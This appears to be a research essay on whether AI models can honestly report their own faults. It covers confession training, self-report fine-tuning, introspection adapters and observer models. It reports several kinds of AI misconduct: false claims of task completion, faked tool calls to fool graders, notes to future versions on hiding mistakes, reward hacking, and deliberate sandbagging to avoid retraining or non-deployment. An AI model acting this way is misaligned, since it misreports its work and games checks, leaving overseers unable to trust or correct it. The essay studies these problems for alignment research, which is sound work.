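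Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, varied only the instructions on tasks like those of Guo and colleagues, in which the agent can't obtain the file it needs. With a neutral prompt, Qwen3-8B misleadingly reported that it had completed the task in 73.6% of runs. When the prompt asked it to report its limitations, the rate fell to 33.1%. The added instruction contained no information about the task, so the model must often have been able to report the failure without it.

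Xu and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict misleading reports from the model's activations, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93. The predictive signals appeared before the agent wrote its report. But all the misleading runs came from tasks the agent could not complete as requested, while the honest runs included ordinary successes. The classifier may therefore have partly detected that the task was going badly, rather than that the report would be misleading.

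Proof that an agent had the correct information would not establish intent to deceive, since a model might leave out the same facts only because it has learned to write reports that sound successful. Xu and colleagues decline to infer intent for this reason. Guo and colleagues call the behaviour deception, but their definition requires only that the report claim a success the record doesn't support.

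Telling some agents that a person will compare their reports with the logs could help show whether agents overclaim strategically or out of habit. The warning should reduce overclaiming more if it is strategic than if it is habitual. None of these experiments tested this.

The strongest sign of strategic behaviour comes from an incident that Smyth and colleagues describe, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that expected a grader to inspect their transcripts tried out ways of tampering with those transcripts. The evaluation organisation METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Those agents were trying to cheat an evaluation, so their behaviour is poor evidence about why an agent doing an ordinary review claims to have read a file it never opened.

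## Rewarding models for admitting faults

Rewarding honesty can help when an agent has information about a failure but has learned to leave it out of its report. The reward can't supply information that the agent lacks.

Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model repeatedly wrote instructions for its future versions on how to hide mistakes from testers. The article gives no cause, but training rewards are one possible source of such behaviour.

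### How a single reward can teach concealment

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response, a grader scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The grader, often another model, gives a single score that covers many qualities, including correctness, helpfulness, style and safety. If the grader misses a shortcut, a response that cheats can score as well as one that does the real work. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for exploiting such flaws in the grading.

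Suppose an agent can't solve a programming task, so it rewrites the test to make its program pass. The grader doesn't notice, but it would deduct points if the agent mentioned what it had done. With invented scores, the agent's choices look like this:

| After cheating, the agent | One score for everything | Separate score for the answer | Separate score for a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
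| Admits it | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If a single score covers both the answer and the model's account of how it got there, training favours hiding a shortcut. Scoring the two separately lets the model earn an extra reward for admitting the shortcut without lowering its score for the answer. The shortcut still earns full marks for the answer, so separate scoring does not discourage cheating.

### The confession method

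OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method based on this separation:

1. The model answers the user's request as usual.
2. A system message asks it for a report, called a confession, on the answer it has just given.
3. The model writes the confession in three parts. It lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, analyses whether the answer followed each one, and lists any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
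4. A separate reward model scores the confession alone. It checks whether the list of instructions is complete, whether the analysis is accurate, and whether the confession covers the uncertainties.

The confession's score never changes the reward for the answer. The developers included the confession step 25% of the time during training, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. Boaz Barak, one of the researchers, compares the method to a tip line that pays people for reporting their own crimes and doesn't send them to jail.

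The grader of the confession can't tell for certain whether the model broke an instruction. If it could, the developers could penalise the violation directly. The grader therefore has to judge how well the evidence supports the confession, and a model might learn to fool this grader too.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty will usually be the easier way to earn the reward. They imagine a programming problem on which a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training will favour the hack. When the model then has to write a confession, it no longer needs to solve the problem, only to describe what it did. Let q be the chance that an honest admission convinces the grader, and f the chance that a false denial does. Honesty earns more on average if

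q > f

A grader that accepts half of all false denials is therefore good enough if it accepts more than half of honest admissions. Barak and colleagues expect q, the acceptance rate for honest admissions, to be high because a model that cheated on purpose can point to the evidence, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching a whole answer for faults. Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar threshold for bluffing, where honesty persisted if an honest attempt was rewarded more than a bluff.

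OpenAI tested the argument with a deliberately weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The tasks specified the length of each sentence, such as a letter alternating between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the grader caught fewer violations as training went on. Over the same period, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its violations.

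Barak and colleagues report that the model's confessions were also highly accurate when it had followed the instructions, so it had not simply learned to confess every time. But they did not repeat the training without the confession reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement that reward caused. A wrong word count is also unusually easy to check once the model has reported it.

### Results on GPT-5 Thinking

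OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model released in 2025, to produce confessions. The researchers tested it on 12 sets of tasks they had designed to provoke misconduct, such as cheating, breaking instructions and inventing facts. Most were unlike its training tasks. The model admitted its misconduct at least half the time in 11 of the 12, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research.

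Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior* quotes two examples from MIT Technology Review. In one, the researchers asked the model for code that solved a maths problem in nanoseconds, which is impossible. The model set the code's timer to zero so that no time seemed to have passed, then explained this in its confession. In the other, the model had to answer ten simple maths questions and was warned that developers would wipe and retrain it if it got more than half right. It deliberately answered five of them wrongly, and its confession identified all five.

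Averaged over the test sets, the false-negative rate was 4.4%. In most statistical work, this term means the share of actual faults that a test misses. OpenAI instead counts the runs in which the model misbehaved and did not admit it, as a share of all runs:

false-negative rate = share of runs with misconduct × share of that misconduct the model does not admit

GPT-5 Thinking's false-negative rate of 4.4% is the share of all runs in which it misbehaved and did not admit it. It could have admitted much less than 95.6% of its misconduct, depending on how often it misbehaved. For example, a model that misbehaves in 20% of runs and admits it 75% of the time has a false-negative rate of 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%. A model that misbehaves in 5% of runs and never admits it has the same rate.

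The five test sets on hallucination, in which a model states invented facts, allow a more detailed calculation. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives these shares of all runs:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model hallucinated in 42.1% of runs and admitted it in 93% of those (39.2 / 42.1). It also falsely confessed in 21% of the runs without a hallucination (11.0 / 53.2). These two groups make up only 95.3% of runs, so the breakdown is missing some. OpenAI attributes most errors in confessions to confusion and describes the study as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data.

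### The effect of training

Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after training, using a newer and somewhat improved training run. A judge model received a definition of the misconduct each test targeted and sorted the confessions into five types: those that listed the misconduct as a failure to meet an instruction, mentioned it elsewhere, expressed uncertainty about it, left it out, or denied it.

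Training made the model more likely to list its misconduct as a failure, and less likely to report uncertainty, when it had misbehaved. Training made little difference when the model had not misbehaved, because most of those confessions were already correct.

This improvement may come from more thorough and decisive reports rather than greater honesty. When OpenAI's researchers examined the errors in the untrained model's confessions, they found no deliberate omissions. More thorough reports are still valuable, but testing whether training makes the model more honest requires a situation in which the untrained model lies in its confession.

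Results seemed to get worse on one test, which measured sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. When the researchers read the confessions, most of the apparent failures turned out to be borderline cases. The model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain its more worrying motive, which was to stay below the score at which developers would refuse to deploy it.

### Confessions and written reasoning

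An overseer could instead read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In the sandbagging example, GPT-5 Thinking planned in its chain of thought which questions to get wrong, so an overseer could see the plan without asking about it. A confession, however, covers only what its fixed format asks for, and Barak and colleagues accept that a model might answer every question honestly and still not reveal a problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

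Barak and colleagues also compared how well a second model could monitor GPT-5 Thinking using its confession, its chain of thought or both. The monitor often did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some cases. Many of the tests were about whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which is not necessarily misconduct and so may not belong in a confession. They expect confessions to do better in tests of reward hacking, but have not yet made that comparison.

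Confessions have the advantage of not depending on readable reasoning. OpenAI found that they still worked when the model answered without a chain of thought. While writing a confession, the model can draw on the activations from its original answer, which a text-only monitor cannot access. Barak and colleagues have not measured how much this access helps. They suggest testing whether a model's confessions are more accurate about its own answers than about another model's.

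### Self-report fine-tuning

The confession experiments mostly put pressure on the model's answer rather than on its later report. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, instead tested models that were explicitly told to keep a secret. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each appearing once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. After each answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the model had to reply honestly. The training covered both the answer and the reply, so the model learned to answer wrongly half the time and then admit it.

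The researchers then gave the model long tasks, with a hidden objective in the system prompt and an instruction never to reveal it. For example, a travel agent had to book only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and a tutor had to get the user's email address. In control runs, the model had only the user's task. After each run, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective and what it was.

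They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of admissions that are true) and recall (the share of hidden objectives that the model admits):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | GPT-4.1 | After self-report fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for admitting a hidden objective | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the objective revealed, by task | 0% | 28–100% |

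False admissions in the control runs stayed at or below 1%. For the second measure, Li and colleagues split each objective into three details and counted a detail only if the model revealed it in at least half of ten interrogations. The lowest result, 28%, is therefore an average of slightly less than one detail per objective. The model revealed more when the interrogation began with a multiple-choice question, and denied or refused more often when it began with open questions.

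In a harder version, the system prompt also gave the model a decoy, an innocent objective that it could mention if it let slip that it had a second one. The share of true details stayed the same in three of the four tasks, and the model mentioned the decoy in only 10% to 32% of interrogations. The training affected the model's admissions but did not significantly change how often it completed its hidden objective or escaped detection by a monitor.

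Li and colleagues then tested which part of the training mattered. When they trained the model only on the admissions and supplied the wrong answers as existing text, detection fell sharply on two tasks and the model revealed no details on any task. GPT-4.1 could already tell whether such answers were true, so it may have had little to learn from these examples. Training it only to give wrong answers lowered its accuracy at judging them from 99% to 72%, where guessing gives 50%. The full training thus seems to create some dishonesty and then correct it, and the correction carries over to other situations.

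Another version used very hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training it to say that its answers were wrong, which was true, removed most of the benefit. Training it to say that they were right, which was false but was what it believed, restored much of the benefit. Self-report fine-tuning therefore seems to teach a model to report what it believes. That doesn't help if the model is mistaken about itself, so training for accurate self-knowledge is a separate task.

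The secrecy instruction makes the result harder to interpret, since a model can reveal its objective because it has become more honest or less obedient. When the system prompt conflicted with a user's instruction, GPT-4.1 followed the system prompt 72% of the time before fine-tuning and 61% after. Li and colleagues think this decline contributed to the admissions but was probably not the main cause. A drop of 11 percentage points looks too small to explain a change from almost no admissions to almost complete detection.

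### Faults the model does not recognise

A model can't knowingly confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that when a model failed to confess, the cause was almost always ambiguous instructions or an error the model had not recognised. Barak and colleagues argue that rewarding confessions works best for deliberate and serious misconduct, which matters most, because it gives the model the most evidence to report.

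This is a reasonable answer if an overseer is mainly worried about scheming. It is less reassuring for everyday work, where an agent may pay the wrong person and sincerely report success. The confession format may reduce such errors a little, since it makes the model check each instruction in turn. In experiments by Sethi and colleagues, a similar requirement to state whether a retrieval had worked greatly reduced fabricated answers. But rechecking the answer only helps if the context contains evidence of the mistake or the model can infer it.

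### Graders that can be fooled

If false denials convince the grader more often than honest admissions do, the same training will teach a model to deny. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training against a lie detector can make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught a large share of lies, when the training used responses from a source other than the current model, and when a strong penalty kept the model close to its original version. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, the deception rate ranged from 95% to 25%, depending on how strong the penalty was.

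Better lie detectors are hard to train. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned detectors on lies told by open models. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, the detectors barely did better than models that were only prompted to look for lies, and larger prompted models often beat them.

An admission of fault is easier to grade than even a detailed denial, because it gives the confession grader a specific passage to check. OpenAI's weak-grader experiment shows that training can still favor honest confessions when the grader is poor, but only for one simple kind of violation.

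Developers can also undermine the method by penalising the misconduct that a model confesses. Admitting misconduct then lowers the model's reward, as it did with a single reward. ML Safety Newsletter warns that this kind of training favours dishonest models that hide their faults as well as honest models that have none. A developer can safely use confessions to find and repair a faulty task or grader, but feeding them back into the model's reward is risky.

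### Objectives learned in training

Li and colleagues put the hidden objective in the system prompt, where the model could read it during the interrogation, as could an overseer with access to the prompt. When they had a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4.1 answer questions about runs by the ordinary model, the copy detected hidden objectives almost as well as before, though it revealed fewer details and was no longer robust to decoys. Much of the success therefore came from honestly reporting what was in the context, which another model can also do.

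An objective acquired in training is stored in a model's weights, and the model may be unable to describe it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to such objectives. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) provide a partial test in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They trained Claude models on honest answers to questions about harmful instructions and earlier lies, then tested them in five unrelated situations where the original models were often dishonest. The average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% with a prompt that encouraged honesty.

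The closest test of a learned objective used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In an earlier study, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had trained it to exploit flaws in the models that graded it, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it did so. Honesty training raised its honesty rate to only 36%, compared with 10% for prompting alone. Wang and colleagues are unsure how well this model can identify its own goal, so they can't say how high the rate could go.

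The same uncertainty affects many experiments with models trained to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that such models often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. If training has replaced a model's original belief, its false statement is not a lie, and rewarding honesty can't recover the truth.

Wang and colleagues also tried training models to be completely honest in a separate channel marked by special tags. This worked no better than ordinary honesty training. The models still sometimes lied in the honest channel, and training that channel also made their ordinary answers more honest, so the two were never fully separate. OpenAI's confessions rely on a similar separation, but OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning across many ordinary tasks, which may separate the two more effectively. Researchers could test this by comparing the confession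 format with an ordinary follow-up question, in a model with a strong incentive to lie in both.

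## Training models to read their own state

If a model lacks information about what fine-tuning has taught it, or about how a different prompt would have changed its answer, it has to learn these facts before it can report them honestly. Developers can train it to report them, but they need many correct answers to train on. They can get these answers by implanting behaviours in the model, using its fine-tuning data, or sampling its replies and recording what it does.

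### One adapter for many models

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, implanted known behaviours in copies of one base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They chose a behaviour, such as playing down fire risks, and usually had the base model act it out under instructions in a system prompt.
2. They fine-tuned a copy of the base model on the resulting text, so that the copy behaved this way without instructions.
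3. They repeated this for hundreds of behaviours, including harmless quirks and behaviours with hidden triggers.
4. They attached one new adapter, the introspection adapter, to each copy in turn and trained it to make the copy describe its own behaviour.
5. They attached the finished adapter to models with unfamiliar behaviours and asked general questions, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics.

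*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) states the idea formally. If θ₀ stands for the base model's weights, copy i has the weights θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ, where τᵢ is the change that fine-tuning made. Training adjusts the shared adapter A to minimise the average of

−log p(correct description | question; θ₀ + τᵢ + A)

over all copies and questions. The questions give little away and A is the same for every copy, so the adapter can find the right description only through the effects of τᵢ. Shenoy and colleagues then used DPO to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

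Researchers tested the introspection adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that were each trained to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattering users, and then trained to deny it. An AI agent used an auditing tool to investigate each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 59% of investigations with the introspection adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

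The adapter also worked on models that Shenoy and colleagues had trained to answer harmful requests in a cipher while behaving normally in plain text. Another model condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses. The guesses included the right behaviour 57.8% of the time, and did so at least once for seven of the nine models. The reports described a willingness to help with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher.

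Results were weaker on a Llama version of the model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in its graders. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of 52 related behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but it did not report the underlying goal of pleasing the graders. On two models trained to underperform on purpose, 33% of answers claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of answers from similar models without that training. The details mostly resembled the adapter's training examples, such as a claim to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password.

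The adapter tends to falsely report a behaviour from its training when applied to a model that has none of them. The mix of training examples also affects how readily it reports harm. Adding harmless role-play models to the training reduced correct reports on AuditBench's misaligned models from 40.5% to 25.6%.

A fault in the base model is harder for the adapter to report than one that fine-tuning adds later. In one test with two behaviours, correct reports dropped from 22–26% of answers to 8–10% when the behaviour was already in the base model. The adapter has probably learned to describe how a fine-tuned copy differs from the base model, and a fault that every copy shares with the base is not part of that difference.

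Correct reports on new behaviours of familiar kinds rose with model size, from 37.7% for a model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. A minimal adapter in a single layer of the 14-billion-weight model did 69% as well as the full adapter. An adapter that small could hardly store hundreds of descriptions, so most of the information must already be in the fine-tuned copy.

### One adapter for each audited model

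Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that introspection adapters are much less consistent than one would expect from the averages. They tested one adapter on eight fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each copy 100 general questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the behaviour.

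The adapter's hit rate ranged from 1.00 on a copy that slipped French phrases into English replies to 0.00 on a copy that switched to French entirely. Nearly every answer from the French-switching copy was misleading because it confidently described some other behaviour.

The hit rate also depended on how a copy had learned its behaviour. When Kutsyk and Zieliński changed only the fine-tuning configuration (the size, strength and layers of the adapter that gave the copy its behaviour), the hit rate for French phrases fell from 1.00 to 0.10. The adapter that Izawa and colleagues trained to report numerical precision similarly failed on unfamiliar quantization methods.

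Both perfect scores were on behaviours that were probably in the introspection adapter's training data, judging by its released training script. On the other hand, the adapter for Qwen3-14B is a weaker version of the method. Shenoy and colleagues got their best results with a 70-billion-parameter model, which may be more consistent.

Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate reporting adapter for each model under audit, using the data that went into fine-tuning it. They begin by finding a direction in the activations that stands for the behaviour:

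v = mean activation on the fine-tuning prompts − mean activation on ordinary prompts

The adapter then learns to move the model's activations towards v while the model answers general questions about itself. This alone might make the model act out the behaviour, for instance by answering in French, so the training also keeps the activations near a direction that separates describing a behaviour in plain English from performing it. A third term in the training loss keeps the answers fluent.

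The average hit rate across the eight copies was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the introspection adapter, and no copy scored below 0.10. Invented behaviours made up 29% of all answers, compared with 59% for the adapter. An AI judge produced these figures. Labels from independent raters imply a smaller improvement, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 instead of 2.

An adapter built from fine-tuning data might only repeat what the data contains. To check, Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a separate adapter for each of five stages of the same fine-tuning run. The hit rate was at most 0.08 while the model had barely learned to switch to French, and above 0.50 once it had learned to. The reports therefore depend on what the model has learned. But each adapter learns to reproduce a pattern that the researchers have already extracted. The result shows that the model can put this pattern into words, but doesn't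 show that it could find the behaviour without their help.

An auditor who has the fine-tuning data can read it directly, so the reports are most useful when a behaviour spreads beyond the training examples. One copy had learned to give absurd answers to trivia questions, and 420 of its 500 self-descriptions mentioned a general tendency, such as saying untrue things. This count also comes from the AI judge, and the independent raters agreed with only about 30% of its labels of this kind. Both types of adapter are unreliable about triggers and often report a nonexistent one for a behaviour they have correctly named.

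### An observer inside the model

Both kinds of adapter describe habits that fine-tuning has added. An overseer may also want to know whether a model lied in a particular reply, or how it would have answered a different prompt. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a way to train a model to answer such questions.

Markers in a chat model's context show where the user's turns and the assistant's turns begin. The researchers added markers for two more roles, one that asks about the assistant and an "observer" that answers in the third person. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and processes the same conversation. For example, it might predict how the assistant's reply will begin, or say afterward whether the assistant lied. The software leaves these questions and answers out of the assistant's context, so they can't influence its later replies.

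The separate role lets developers reward the observer only for accuracy, while the assistant's training also rewards other things, such as pleasing the user. OpenAI's confessions use a similar separation, but the observer also has to learn things about the assistant that the assistant itself may not know.

The researchers trained an adapter on Qwen3.6-27B in two stages. The first used about 50,000 examples, half predictions and half about hidden traits. For a prediction, the researchers sampled five replies to a prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote questions and answers about what at least four of the replies had in common. The observer saw only the prompt. For a hidden trait, a system prompt told the assistant to behave a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and Haiku wrote a question and answer about the reply. The observer saw the reply but not the system prompt. About 15% of the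 hidden-trait answers quoted a different reply from the one they were supposed to describe.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning taught the observer to reason in writing before answering. One task was to predict how an edit to the prompt would change the assistant's behaviour. In one example, the assistant treated a Spanish phrase as a greeting in 3 of 10 replies, and the observer had to predict the rate after the removal of a paragraph. The researchers sampled ten new replies and found the behaviour in 2. For a prediction p and a measured rate y, the observer earns

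reward = 1 − (p − y)²

A prediction of 20% earns 1 here and a prediction of 90% earns 0.51, ignoring a small adjustment that the researchers make to y. The other task was to pick the correct description of the assistant's next reply from several options. The wrong options described replies by four other models, so knowing how AI assistants generally behave was not enough to pick the correct one.

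Training the observer can also change the assistant, since they share weights. To limit this, the researchers alternated the observer's training with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes replies as the assistant and training pulls its token probabilities back towards the original model's.

They then tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour that its training had not targeted:

| Test | What the observer has to detect | Items | AUROC |
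|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The assistant changed its moral verdict to agree with the user | 1,500 | 0.863 |
| Lies under pressure | It gave a different answer from its usual one because the user mentioned a harmful purpose | 146 | 0.814 |
| Reward hacking | It tried to cheat on a coding test | 40 | 0.985 |
| False claims | It claimed to be human or to have run code | 400 | 0.984 |
| Value leakage | Its numerical estimate shifts if, say, a high figure would send money to a bad cause | 262 | 0.890 |

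The replies came from the original Qwen3.6-27B. Each method gave probabilities for fixed answers such as "yes" and "no", without reasoning first. The averages over the five tests were:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Similar training, but the assistant reports on itself | 0.877 |
| Honesty training | 0.864 |
| Outside model (GLM-5.3) that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation decoder, an adapter trained to answer questions about activations | 0.796 |
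| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

Adding a prompt that encourages honesty raises the honesty-trained model's score to 0.884, which narrows the observer's lead. The remaining gap comes entirely from the value leakage test, where the observer scored 0.890 and the honesty-trained model 0.767. Both averaged about 0.91 on the other four tests.

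The reward-hacking score is also uncertain. There were only 20 positive and 20 negative items, so a single item can change the score by up to 0.05.

The observer did worse when it reasoned before stating a probability. Reinforcement learning raised its score in this mode from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as GLM-5.3 with reasoning (0.822). The researchers suspect that a stated percentage carries less information than the model's answer probabilities. Without reasoning, the observer reached an AUROC of at least 0.904 after the first stage of training alone, so reinforcement learning probably contributed little to the main result. Overseers who can't see the answer probabilities would have to use the weaker mode.

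On 489 multiple-choice questions about what the assistant would write, asked before it replied, the activation decoder was right 71% of the time, the observer 63% and the untrained assistant 58%. The decoder may have done best because its training had included questions of this kind.

### What shared weights show

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* attributes part of the observer's success to privileged access, mainly because Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super did much worse after training on the same data. (The paper's detailed results for Inkling-Small reach only 0.663, not 0.684.) But these two models also did poorly at detecting false claims from the transcript alone, which requires no privileged access. GLM-5.3 achieved an AUROC of 0.995 on this test, while Inkling-Small scored at most 0.627 and Nemotron 0.599. Their low averages therefore can't be due only to a lack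 of access to the assistant's weights.

Sycophancy is a better test, because the transcript often contains no sign that the user's opinion changed the verdict. GLM-5.3 scored 0.697 on a set of 400 sycophancy items, below the observer's 0.863 on the full set. The original Qwen model scored 0.608 when it read the transcript as an outsider would, so sharing the assistant's weights was not enough without training. The observer's advantage may be real but have a simple explanation. The task is to determine whether the assistant's verdict would have been different if the user had not given an opinion. A model with the assistant's weights can judge the case again without the opinion and compare the two verdicts, much as Binder and colleagues suggested that models simulate themselves.

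Singh and colleagues have a similar explanation for earlier results in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Li and colleagues trained several models to describe the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B. Each model received a feature as a list of numbers and had to say what kind of text activates it. Llama 3.1 8B described these features better than larger or unrelated models did, which Li and colleagues called privileged access. Singh and colleagues argue that training optimises a model to work with its own representations, whereas another model first has to translate them.

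The scores that Li and colleagues report (out of 100) largely support this reply:

| Explaining model | New features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with an adapter | 76.0 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, an earlier model | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, learning to translate from scratch | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with translation trained beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |

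Preparing the translation in advance closed most of the 70-billion-parameter model's gap on features and about half of its gap on complete activations. Llama 3 8B did about as well as the target model itself, so the advantage extends to closely related models.

The translation argument applies less directly to the observer, because the outside models received ordinary text. But the observer starts with weights that already produce the behaviour it has to predict. This can count as privileged access under definitions that compare a model with outsiders, and it is useful to an overseer whether or not we call it that. It is not evidence of the second-order process that Singh and colleagues require for introspection.

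The training data gives little reason to expect such a process. All the labels describe visible replies, so training doesn't reward the observer for reporting a state that doesn't affect those replies. In the hidden-trait examples, the observer doesn't see the system prompt that caused the behaviour, so the instruction is missing from its activations too. The researchers leave open whether the observer introspects or only models the assistant's behaviour.

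Other training experiments have produced conflicting results on whether models can predict their own behaviour better than other models can. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve three models' predictions of their own behaviour, but a Qwen model could then predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. They did find an advantage for self-prediction on one task with Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The results of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also conflict on this point with those of *Would this change your answer?*, which supplied the method for the observer's questions about edited prompts. Training a model nearly identical to Qwen3.6-27B on the observer's data would be a fairer comparison than using unrelated models.

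Researchers could also change the assistant's activations without changing the text and check whether the observer's answers change to match. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses two tests, one of them on new text, for models trained to report their own activations, and counts the reports as faithful only if a model does well on both.

### When the model changes

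A reporter that learned about one version of a model may keep describing that version after the model changes. Training the observer changed the assistant despite the distillation. The assistant's median reply fell from 178 words to 140 on the prediction prompts and from 462 to 314 on the hidden-trait prompts. Only 70% of the prediction labels and 34% of the hidden-trait labels still fitted its new replies. The 34% figure exaggerates the change, because each hidden-trait label described one particular reply and might not have fitted a second reply from the original model either.

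The observer still scored 0.899 on replies from the changed assistant, and every other method improved on average. Asking the assistant directly now scored 0.892, up from 0.776, so most of the benefit was available without the observer. The researchers don't know why the other methods improved. The assistant may have picked up the observer's ability to report on itself, or its activations may have become easier to read.

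Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, investigated when a model's reports keep up with changes in its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if they removed part of the prompt, such as a hint. The labels came from the model's behaviour before this training. The training minimised

error in the explanations + λ × departure from the original behaviour

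With λ = 1, the behaviour still changed somewhat. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. With λ = 0, the behaviour changed more and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

Guo and colleagues then varied how many labels matched the model's current behaviour. Explanations followed the behaviour when at least 70% of the labels matched, but accuracy collapsed at 60%. This threshold isn't universal, because labels from a Llama model also produced explanations that fitted Qwen's current behaviour best, even though they agreed with Qwen's labels on only 53% of examples. Accuracy did fall, from 88% to 69%. The wrong labels in the threshold experiment were random, and random errors may do more harm than labels based on another model's consistent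 behaviour.

A model trained to explain its behaviour can also explain behaviour it has newly learned. Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions without training it to explain them, and it explained its behaviour on those questions correctly 90.5% of the time. However, the model learned these answers during its training in self-explanation, so the experiments don't show whether its reports would stay accurate if a developer fine-tuned it afterwards. The finding also may not apply to the observer and the introspection adapters, which are small additions, because Guo and colleagues changed all of the model's weights.

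In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, the adapter is off while the model processes the text under examination and on for the question. The adapter therefore learns to describe the original model's computation, which training the adapter can't change.

An introspection adapter should in principle keep working after later fine-tuning, since it is meant to describe what fine-tuning has added. But Kutsyk and Zieliński's results suggest that an unfamiliar configuration alone can make it fail. Their own method requires developers to train a new adapter after every change.

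Further training that made the assistant deceptive might also make the observer deceptive, because they share weights. The researchers have not tested the observer on models that acquired hidden objectives through fine-tuning. They advise developers not to use the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer.

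## How overseers can use and check self-reports

A false report that all is well can do more harm than no report, because it gives people a reason to stop looking for the fault. One example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. After a pump failed, pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system and a relief valve opened to let it out. The valve then stuck open while control room instruments indicated that it was closed, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

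A light on the control panel showed that the electric power for opening the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. But it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Unaware that they were losing cooling water, the operators cut back the emergency supply, and the core overheated and partly melted. The pipe below the valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign of an open valve. The operators dismissed the reading because a slight leak normally kept the pipe hot.

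IChemE, an institution of chemical engineers, concludes that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate proxy for a valve's position. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to indicate the actual position of such valves in the control room. A line in a system prompt stating that a filter is on has the same weakness as the command signal, because it records what someone meant to happen. A model that repeats the line adds no evidence that the filter works.

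### What an all-clear is worth

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs, 1% of which contain a fault. The agent reports half of the faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of the healthy runs:

| | Reports a fault | Reports no fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| No fault | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 149 | 9,851 | 10,000 |

About a third of the 149 alarms are real. Among the 9,851 all-clears, 50 are wrong, so an all-clear lowers the risk of a fault only from 1% to about 0.51%. In general, if p is the fault rate, h the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

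P(fault | all clear) = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

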